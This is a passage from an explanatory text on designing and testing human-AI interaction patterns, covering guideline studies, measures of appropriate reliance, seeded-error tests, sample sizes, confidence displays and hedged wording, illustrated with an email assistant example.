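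### IBM's trials with designers and product teams

Weisz and colleagues adapted Microsoft's approach for generative AI and added a trial with teams designing products. They drew seven principles from research and commercial applications, then revised the set to eight after feedback from a research workshop and from designers at IBM.

Eighteen IBM practitioners, nearly all user-experience designers, then inspected nine generative AI products, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Two people examined each product. The evaluators found 286 examples, including at least one for every strategy they tested. Amershi and colleagues had given their participants examples of each guideline in advance, but the IBM team hid the strategies for a principle until the evaluators had looked for their own examples of it. This made it easier to find strategies missing from the list. The evaluators'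 examples led to three new strategies, including one to let both the user and the AI edit an output.

The inspection also found a lot of repetition. One evaluator wrote, "Again?? I'm not copying my examples another time". Five evaluators found that almost all the strategies for exploration and optimisation overlapped with others, so the team turned those two principles into user goals, leaving six principles.

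The final list reflects the IBM team's judgement as well as the test results. Four evaluators who had inspected image or music generators said that the principle on trust and reliance was not relevant to them. The team sensibly kept it and added examples of risks in creative work, such as bias.

In the last round, two IBM teams used the principles in 90-minute workshops. Four people working on an existing tool for testing prompts came up with 46 design ideas, and ten people planning a chat tool for user researchers came up with 56. One participant said many of the ideas could go on a future roadmap. No team did the same exercise without the principles, so nobody knows how many of these ideas the two teams would have had anyway.

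Weisz and colleagues finally asked the 18 evaluators to rate the clarity of the revised principles, and 14 replied. The average rating rose from 4.29 to 4.58 out of 5, a small but statistically significant improvement. Familiarity may explain some of the increase, since the evaluators had already spent an hour with an earlier version.

### Fourteen principles from 106 papers

Zhu and colleagues built their principles for agents from published research. In April 2026 they searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for papers since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. The search returned 216 records, of which 106 passed screening. The team found 15 recurring themes and turned them into principles, then removed one because it concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour. A title search is easy to repeat, but it misses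 papers that use other words, such as "assistant" or "copilot".

Three of the researchers used the principles to evaluate nine agents. They spent about an hour and a half with each agent, first as a new user and then as a returning one, and rated every applicable principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, followed by Claude's chat assistant at +0.64 and the coding agent Claude Code at +0.43. The lowest averages went to the companion app Character.ai (−0.36), the academic search engine Consensus (−0.31), the personal finance assistant Pine AI (−0.25) and the mental health app Ash (−0.20).

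Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least. The evidence for this worrying conclusion is weak. Each rating came from one evaluator, so a gap between two products may partly reflect who scored them. The averages also cover different sets of principles. For example, the evaluators could rate recovery from different types of failure in only four of the nine agents, because failures are hard to provoke in a short trial. The sensitive group also includes an academic search engine, which is an odd fit.

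The principles are based more on the 106 papers than on this trial. Some of those papers measured what people achieved as well as what they liked. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which explanations of an agent's behaviour improved human performance, especially in complex systems. They cite another in which an agent's implicit communication improved task results but reduced users' understanding.

Many of these studies predate agents built on language models, so their findings may not apply to current agents. Earlier agents often followed scripts or worked in a single domain, while current ones use tools and hold open-ended conversations. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, which does not depend on the technology. They argue that if simple agents needed to set expectations and share control, more capable ones need to do so even more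 urgently.

This reply works better for some principles than for others. People can trust any agent too much, so the advice to set accurate expectations should still apply when the technology changes. The principle of shared repair is less likely to carry over. In the 2022 study behind it, Foosherian and colleagues asked whether users or agents should adapt to the other's phrasing after a misunderstanding. Language models handle unfamiliar phrasing far better than earlier chatbots did. An email agent is more likely to interpret the request correctly but choose the wrong thread, and the study did not address how people want to repair that kind of error.

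### How teams use guidelines

Good guidelines achieve little if product teams ignore them. In a 2007 study cited by Weisz and colleagues, the websites of 500 companies followed an average of only 5.5 of 11 general web design guidelines.

When teams do use guidelines, they use them for more than checking interfaces. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) studied the use of Google's People + AI Guidebook. Practitioners used it to address design problems, educate people, communicate with other professions and develop their own internal resources. They wanted more help with generating ideas and defining the problem at the start of a project, so that they could avoid products that fail. Checking an interface does not help much at that stage, because an email assistant could follow all 18 of Microsoft's guidelines and still do something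 nobody wants.

Designers need to communicate with other professions because they cannot apply some guidelines alone. For example, to have the email assistant ask which thread the user means, a designer needs to know whether the engineers can detect when two threads are almost equally likely. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) is an interview study of how designers, engineers, data scientists and managers collaborate in AI product teams. Its subtitle presents "leaky abstractions" as an aid to such teams. In software, the term refers to technical details that show through a layer meant to hide them.

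Teams may also struggle to judge their own work. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) reports interviews with ten AI practitioners at a large technology company about a planned tool for applying responsible-AI guidelines. The practitioners found it hard to picture how well their systems matched the guidelines, so the researchers decided the tool should help teams reflect on this afterwards. Those guidelines concern responsible development rather than interaction, but a team checking its own interface against a list could have the same difficulty.

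Catalogues can supply knowledge that a designer lacks. When Sheng and colleagues tested their healthcare patterns in a workshop, a designer with limited medical and AI expertise sketched a tool for spotting patients at risk of complications after surgery. He then used the patterns as a checklist and realised that clinicians would need to see reference ranges beside each patient's values. The example is encouraging, but Sheng and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and the workshop produced sketches rather than working tools.

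IBM's experience offers some evidence that guidelines can influence a real product. Designers found the original guide too long, so Weisz and colleagues also wrote versions with a paragraph or a single sentence for each principle and strategy. At an internal event with 62 people, participants used the principles to inspect a recently released IBM product. Within an hour they identified ten usability issues and six feature ideas. The product team later added several of the recommendations to its roadmap.

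### Why a popular pattern can still fail

A pattern could pass all these tests and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose the email assistant puts a link to the source message beside each delivery date. Designers would probably find the feature relevant and easy to understand, and the survey on explanations suggests that nearly everyone would prefer a product with it. But if the link reassures people who never open it, they may send more wrong dates than before.

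The trials of the Microsoft, IBM and Carnegie Mellon lists could not detect this, because none of them measured how often people accepted wrong output. To find out, the team would have to give people drafts, some with wrong dates, with and without the link, and count how many of the wrong ones they send. Until then, a team can use the guidelines to decide what to build and what to inspect, but it should not assume that following them will prevent mistakes.

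## Defining success and testing whether a pattern achieves it

Before testing the source link, the email assistant's team has to decide what result would count as success. The link succeeds if users send fewer wrong drafts without rejecting more correct ones or spending much longer on each email. Trust ratings and acceptance rates are easy to measure, but both can go up while more wrong dates reach clients.

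### Why trust ratings and acceptance rates mislead

A trust questionnaire alone can miss a design's effect, because a design can change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, those who saw these explanations switched to its answer in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Yet the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.4 and 4.45 out of 7.

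Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow AI advice, which means the scores explained about 18% of the variation. Following advice is also only useful when the advice is right. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to have lower trust scores, so a design that gets users to check sources might lower the rating.

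A questionnaire can still show whether users have noticed a change in quality. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes two trust scales whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. It also describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI. That distinction is closer to what a designer needs to know, although people who use AI thoughtlessly may not report it accurately.

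Acceptance rates measure behaviour, but they count a wrong draft as a success if the user sends it. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested a writing tool that gave students both sound and flawed suggestions. When students had to justify their decisions in writing, they accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions instead of 65%, and their acceptance of sound ones did not change significantly. A team trying to maximise acceptance would have rejected this design.

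The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the product. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones. If a new version attracts more of these programmers, its acceptance rate will rise even if the design is no better.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that do distinguish right from wrong advice:

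- **Correct switching:** of the cases in which the user was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
- **Holding firm:** of the cases in which the user was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer. Their name for this is relative self-reliance.

Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

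Suppose users of the email assistant make 200 yes-or-no decisions about whether an email needs a reply today. Users alone would get 140 right, and the AI alone would get 160. The table shows how these answers overlap and how many decisions end up right under two designs, assuming that users keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right in the end: Design A | Right in the end: Design B |
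|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Only the AI | 48 | 36 | 30 |
| Only the user | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| Neither | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 155 | 163 |

People who review an AI's answers improve on them only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Under Design A, users correctly switch to the AI's answer in 75% of cases (36 of 48), but correctly hold firm against it in only 25% (7 of 28). They correct seven of the AI's errors and introduce 12, so they get five fewer decisions right than the AI alone. Under Design B, users correctly switch less often, in 62.5% of cases, but hold firm in 75%. They correct 21 errors and introduce 18, so they get three more decisions right than the AI alone.

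A team that chose by acceptance rate would have picked Design A, the worse design, because users end up with the AI's answer in 181 of the 200 decisions under Design A and 161 under Design B. Even Design B could be much better, since someone who always knew whom to believe would get 188 right.

In practice, people are often too reluctant to switch to the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in only 34% of cases where it was correct, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. At those rates, users in the 200-decision example would get about 151 right, more than the 140 they would manage alone but fewer than the AI's 160.

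A team should report the two rates separately, because a design can improve one while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched correctly more often when explanations included examples than when explanations only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples held firm less often than people who saw no explanation.

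A combined score can hide this kind of problem, because it rises when people follow all advice a little more often, as long as most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

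Schemmer and colleagues' measures require users to answer before they see the AI's answer. Answering first may make users think harder than they normally would, and it does not suit an assistant that writes the first draft. For such a product, the team can measure overreliance by counting the wrong drafts that users send, and underreliance by counting the correct drafts they reject. It should also give more weight to more serious errors.

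Tests of control patterns should also observe what users do. For example, a team could make an email assistant start archiving the wrong folder in a test mailbox, then record how many users notice, how many manage to stop it, and how many emails it has moved by then. Asking users to rate how much in control they feel would not measure any of this.

### When people and AI do better together

In many studies, the only comparison is between people who use AI and people who work without it. This shows whether the AI helps, but not whether it would have done better on its own.

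*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

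The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both effects:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

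Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for that judgment.

The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Using an email assistant involves both creating a reply and deciding whether to approve it. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

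Most of those experiments predate current chat assistants, but a newer analysis found the same pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. The pattern is more believable because their earlier analysis also found it, using almost entirely different studies.

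The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike the 2024 analysis, it found a larger improvement over people working alone when the AI's output came with explanations. Both findings come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so they are ideas to test rather than proof that either design works.

These averages may also understate what people can achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g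 = −0.31). In studies that gave both, they did better on average (g = 0.30), but that estimate is uncertain, and no study randomly varied the feedback. Still, a team whose users will find out about their mistakes should give test participants feedback too.

The right comparison depends on what the team could realistically build. If a person must be responsible for every email to a client, the AI can't work alone, so the team should compare a new design with the current one and with unaided writing. For sorting newsletters, the AI alone may be acceptable. If it sorts better without review, asking users to approve each decision wastes their time and lowers accuracy.

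### Six ways to test a pattern

The table lists the tests roughly from least to most effort for a team starting from a sketch. Usage logs are easy to read once a product is running, but they come last because they require a working product with enough users.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Missing or confusing features | What users will do |
| Scenario survey | Whether people notice, understand and like a feature | Whether they will use it when busy |
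| Laboratory task | Accuracy, reliance and time on tasks with known answers | Behaviour in users' own work over months |
| Seeded errors | How many known mistakes users catch | How often real mistakes happen |
| Randomized release | Whether a design changes behaviour in real use | Whether accepted output was right, unless someone checks it |
| Usage logs | How real use varies and changes over time | Why users acted, or whether the design caused it |

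Inspections and factorial surveys can remove obvious problems before anyone spends money on the later tests. A few interviews can help at any stage. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recommends small user studies to learn about people's strategies and difficulties, for example by having them think aloud while they work. If users ignore a source link, an interview may reveal that they mistook it for an advertisement.

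**Laboratory tasks** let the team decide exactly what each user sees. For example, it can give participants 20 prepared emails and compare their errors and time with and without the source link. But the participants and stakes may be unrealistic. A crowd worker, for instance, won't lose a client over a wrong delivery date. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

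Researchers often make AI errors more common in experiments than they are in practice. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was normally 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong half the time. This gave them many more cases in which to measure how often people hold firm when the AI is wrong. A team can then apply the measured rates to the real mix of right and wrong answers, as in the 200-decision example. The estimate may be too optimistic, though, because people who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a month.

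**Seeded errors** are known mistakes that a team places in a test to see whether users catch them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used them with 12 experts who rated teaching videos. The experts first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

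Dong and colleagues started with 34 altered scores and discarded eight, either because the experts' ratings were inconclusive or because nobody could have found the error from the video alone. A test of the email assistant needs the same check, since a wrong date is a fair test only if the right one appears somewhere in the thread.

The experts could distinguish wrong scores from right ones to some extent. Given one planted error and one correct score, they would agree less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Dong and colleagues separately measured whether the experts moved their own ratings towards the planted scores, because people who detect an error may not act on it. A user of an email assistant, for example, may doubt a date and send the draft anyway.

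The result of a test depends on which errors are planted. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers rather than people. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. People may also find omissions difficult, so an email test should include a draft that leaves out a client's condition as well as one with the wrong date. Litvak did not know how closely the planted errors resembled real ones and did not measure false alarms. An email test should measure false alarms by including plenty of correct drafts, since a user who rejects everything will catch every error.

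Seeded errors should never reach a real client. The team can use a test mailbox, or block the message and tell the user about the test as soon as she clicks Send.

**Randomized releases** give different designs to randomly chosen groups of real users. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the design. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course, where teaching assistants could accept, edit or dismiss AI-suggested feedback on essays. Students in the AI group produced better final drafts. In the logs, constructive AI comments were associated with better drafts, but AI praise was not.

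That trial worked well because the researchers assessed the drafts as well as counting clicks. The email assistant's team needs a similar measure of quality. It could have reviewers check a random sample of sent emails, with permission, or count follow-up messages that correct a date. Counting follow-ups is easier, but it misses errors that nobody noticed.

**Usage logs** cover far more people and situations than any experiment, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Some of those approvals were probably careless, but most of the requests were probably safe, and the approval rate alone doesn't show how many approvals were careless. Comparisons between groups who chose their own settings are also weak evidence. Anthropic found that business users with automatic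 approval completed about 25% more code changes, but the most productive teams may have been the most likely to turn it on.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose users catch 14% of seeded errors with the current design, about the rate at which paid testers caught a dangerous command in an experiment by Anthropic. The team wants to know whether a new design raises this to 25%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each user sees one seeded error, the number of users needed for each design is approximately:

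(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.14)² ≈ 200

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The middle part accounts for random variation in the results, and the last part is the square of the difference the team wants to detect. The test needs about 400 people, 200 for each design. On average, 28 users would catch the error with the old design and 50 with the new one.

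With 20 users per design, the expected numbers would be about three and five, and chance could easily reverse their order. Smaller improvements require far larger tests. Detecting half the improvement, from 14% to 19.5%, would take about 720 users per design.

Showing ten errors to each of 20 people provides much less evidence than showing one error to each of 200, because a careful user may catch all ten and a careless one none. Users who discover several errors may also start looking for more. A team that cannot recruit 400 people can still test 20 to find serious problems, but should not use that test to claim that users catch more errors with one design than with another.

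### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Seeded errors show that a user has missed a mistake, but only afterwards. If certain behaviour reliably preceded such misses, a product could step in before the user sent, for example, an email containing the mistake. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in the mouse and keyboard logs of 77 people.

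Participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed it to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. In the summary and the trip plan, they measured overreliance by how much of the false information remained in the participant's final work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. They then divided the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones by computer. Five patterns went with higher overreliance:

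- **Frequent copying and pasting.** In trip planning, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. More careful users pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Skipping the instructions.** Careful users often began by reading the task page. This behaviour never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
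- **Constantly referring back.** In the ranking task, some people returned to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Careful users read its answer and then ranked several items themselves.
- **Rough editing.** When summarising the article, people who relied heavily on the chatbot scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while others changed individual words and sentences.
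- **Hesitating, then accepting.** Nine people paused during the ranking task and questioned the chatbot, but ended up adopting its answer.

The last pattern shows that a user who expresses doubt has not necessarily checked the answer carefully. One participant discussed his disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me", but a follow-up question is a poor check when the same system answers it.

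None of these signs is ready to use as an automatic detector. Each came from only one or two of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to build a predictive model. Some participants may have hurried because of the 15-minute limit, and others may have lacked motivation or knowledge. Pasting quickly is also sensible when the text is right. The email assistant's team could use similar signs, such as sending a long draft two seconds after it appears, to decide which situations to study with seeded errors, but it should not use them to label individual users as careless.

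### Habituation and model updates

A pattern that works on the first day may stop working once users get used to it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A 30-decision laboratory session would have ended before that point. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

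To test for habituation, the team can randomly assign some users to receive a seeded error in their first week and others in their fifth. Comparing users still active in week five with everyone who started would be misleading, because people who disliked the product may have left by then. The team should also record how often users open the source links, because a drop would be an early warning of habituation, though a less worrying one if users still catch the seeded errors.

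A pattern also needs retesting when the model is updated, because a team can't tell from the model's own score how much better its users will do. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which tested two older models, Llama-3.1-8B raised people's performance by 16 percentage points and the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24, a much smaller gap than between the two models working alone. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues in which models that did better alone did not always do better with users.

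After an update, the team should first repeat the old seeded-error test so it can compare the results directly. It should then add examples of the new model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Suppose the old model wrote ten wrong drafts in every 100 and users caught six, so four reached clients. If the new model writes five wrong drafts in every 100 but users have become less watchful and catch one, four will still reach clients.

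## Telling users what the system can do and how sure it is

People rarely read every draft with full attention, so a product should help them see which drafts need it. It can describe the system's limits before the first use or show a confidence level with each answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such displays often change what people think of a system without helping them catch more of its mistakes. There is better evidence for hedging in words, but this requires a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

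### Capability statements and example prompts

A capability statement tells new users what the system does and where it tends to fail. The email assistant's statement could read, "I can find, draft and send emails. When a client has several open threads, I sometimes answer the wrong one." It suits any product whose limits people can't guess from the screen, such as one that opens with a blank chat box.

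*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways of setting expectations for an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers made it right only 50% of the time to ensure it fell short. Before starting, some participants saw a gauge reading 50%, some saw four example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, and some saw a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections.

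In a first study with 116 people, the gauge lowered expected accuracy by about 12 percentage points, though people still expected more than 50%. In a second, 325 people handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. The three designs raised acceptance from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale when the assistant mostly missed requests, but made no difference when it mostly raised false alarms, which were easy to ignore. The designs did not help people handle the emails more accurately.

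The slider by itself had a significant effect on acceptance, although it changed nothing because the researchers had fixed in advance which emails the assistant would get right. People apparently felt better about the product because they had a control.

A capability statement can therefore prevent disappointment, but a team should not count on it to prevent errors. Naming the tasks the system does badly is more useful than giving a single average, since "95% accurate" doesn't help users much if nearly all the mistakes are in long threads. The statement also goes out of date when the product changes, for example when an assistant that could only draft messages becomes able to send them.

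Example prompts are ready-made requests that a new user can click, such as "Find the last price I quoted to Ben". They show the range of the system and the kind of wording that works. They mislead when a team picks only requests that never fail, because users will assume that similar requests work as well. Including a failure helps to prevent this. One of Kocielnik and colleagues' four examples was a request that the assistant arguably missed ("Can we discuss in the morning?"). Their examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, but the study did not check whether they did.

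### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is easy to add and needs no estimate of doubt, so it is the natural fallback for a product that cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. But it appears under every answer, so it cannot help users distinguish them either. If ten drafts in 100 contain a wrong date, all 100 carry the warning. A user who takes it seriously still knows only that each draft has a one in ten chance of being wrong, so she has to check all of them or take the risk. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, also identifies repeating one standard text across many kinds of answers as a particular difficulty for AI systems.

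More specific warnings may not do much better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust ratings by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, though a benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation remains possible.

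The result may not carry over to factual errors, because a user can look up a wrong delivery date but can't check flattery the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether "may make mistakes" warnings are similarly limited, but they don't answer the question. Still, a team that measured only trust would have concluded that the banner worked.

### Confidence numbers and bands

Showing a confidence number ("85% sure") or band ("low confidence") with each answer lets users focus on the doubtful ones. This suits products that give many short answers of the same kind, because the team can check a sample to see whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

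Suppose the email assistant answers 200 questions about delivery dates, and the team checks them all:

| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A user who believes the 90% mark expects ten errors in 100 answers and gets 30. One common measure of this problem is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here it is:

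0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.15

The assistant's confidence scores are off by 15 percentage points on average. The simplest fix is to correct the scores, so that users see 70% whenever the model's score is 90%. To do this, the team needs answers from the same kind of task that have been checked for accuracy, and it has to redo the correction when the model changes.

Coarser confidence bands are often less misleading than exact percentages. If a system gets 70 of 100 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 80%, so displaying "70%" overstates the precision. The data may support only two levels, such as "check this date" and no mark.

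Sometimes it is best not to show a confidence score. The assistant in the example was right on 120 of 200 questions, so it could mark every answer "60%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the mark would be no more useful than a general warning. The team should therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would achieve 50%, and the display is not worth having if its scores are close to that. The scores in the table achieve about 60%, counting ties as half, and correcting them does not change this because their order stays the same.

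A product can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities the model gives to each word, by comparing several answers to the same question, or by asking the model how sure it is. Asking is easiest, but a review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that stated confidence is less reliable than word probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives another reason for caution.

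Users can misread even a good confidence score. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A label such as "About 7 in 10 answers like this are right" would be harder to misread.

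Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each, in which a chatbot answered a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and what accompanied it, such as a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or nothing. Among people who saw a confidence display, a high rating raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount, so on average a high confidence rating on a wrong answer offset the effect of its being wrong.

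Most of the people interviewed preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages earned the lowest trust. The differences between displays were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since a confidence rating is of little use to someone who already knows whether the answer is right. The experiment measured opinions about a screenshot, so it does not show how many errors people would catch in their own work.

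### Hedging in words

Readers are less likely to overlook a hedge in the answer itself, such as "I'm not sure, but", than a small label. Hedges suit conversational products and answers for which a percentage would be too precise.

Users learn little about a model's uncertainty when its answers contain no hedges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' explanations favoured the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

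The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to the truth. The researchers selected these cases from existing data, so a live product might do worse. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little about the subject to improve on the model's answer.

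The exact wording matters a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 percentage points, though most writers would treat the phrases as equivalent. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A team should still pick a few phrases, test them, and tie each one to a range of scores, because a model that words its own hedges may give users an unintended impression of how sure it is.

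Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* presents first-person hedges as an example of Pattern 2A, using an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). In the experiment, 404 people answered eight medical questions with yes or no. Most of them saw answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI didn't hedge, they agreed with it 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. When it began some of its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal phrases like "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People without the AI got 74% right, as good a result as any group's, so hedging only offset the harm done by an inaccurate AI.

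### What hedging costs

Product teams worry that hedging makes a product less useful, because users will reject good answers along with bad ones. There is some truth in this. In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. The cost in lost correct answers was small, though, at least for that wording:

| Wording | AI right: users' accuracy without and with a hedge | AI wrong: users' accuracy without and with a hedge |
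|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| "It's unclear, but…" | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The first-person hedge lost three correct decisions for every 100 right answers and gained about eight for every 100 wrong ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, it is worth adding when the share of wrong answers is above:

3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%

For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives about 43%. A team should therefore hedge only the answers that are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. If sending a wrong email is ten times as bad as rejecting a good draft, the threshold drops to about 3%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of AI answers collected in 2023, so a team should repeat the calculation with its own users. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing in context.

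The calculation also shows that the pattern fails when an assistant hedges every answer, including the 95% it gets right. Every answer then has the drawback of a hedge, and the hedges amount to another general warning.

### Marking doubtful passages

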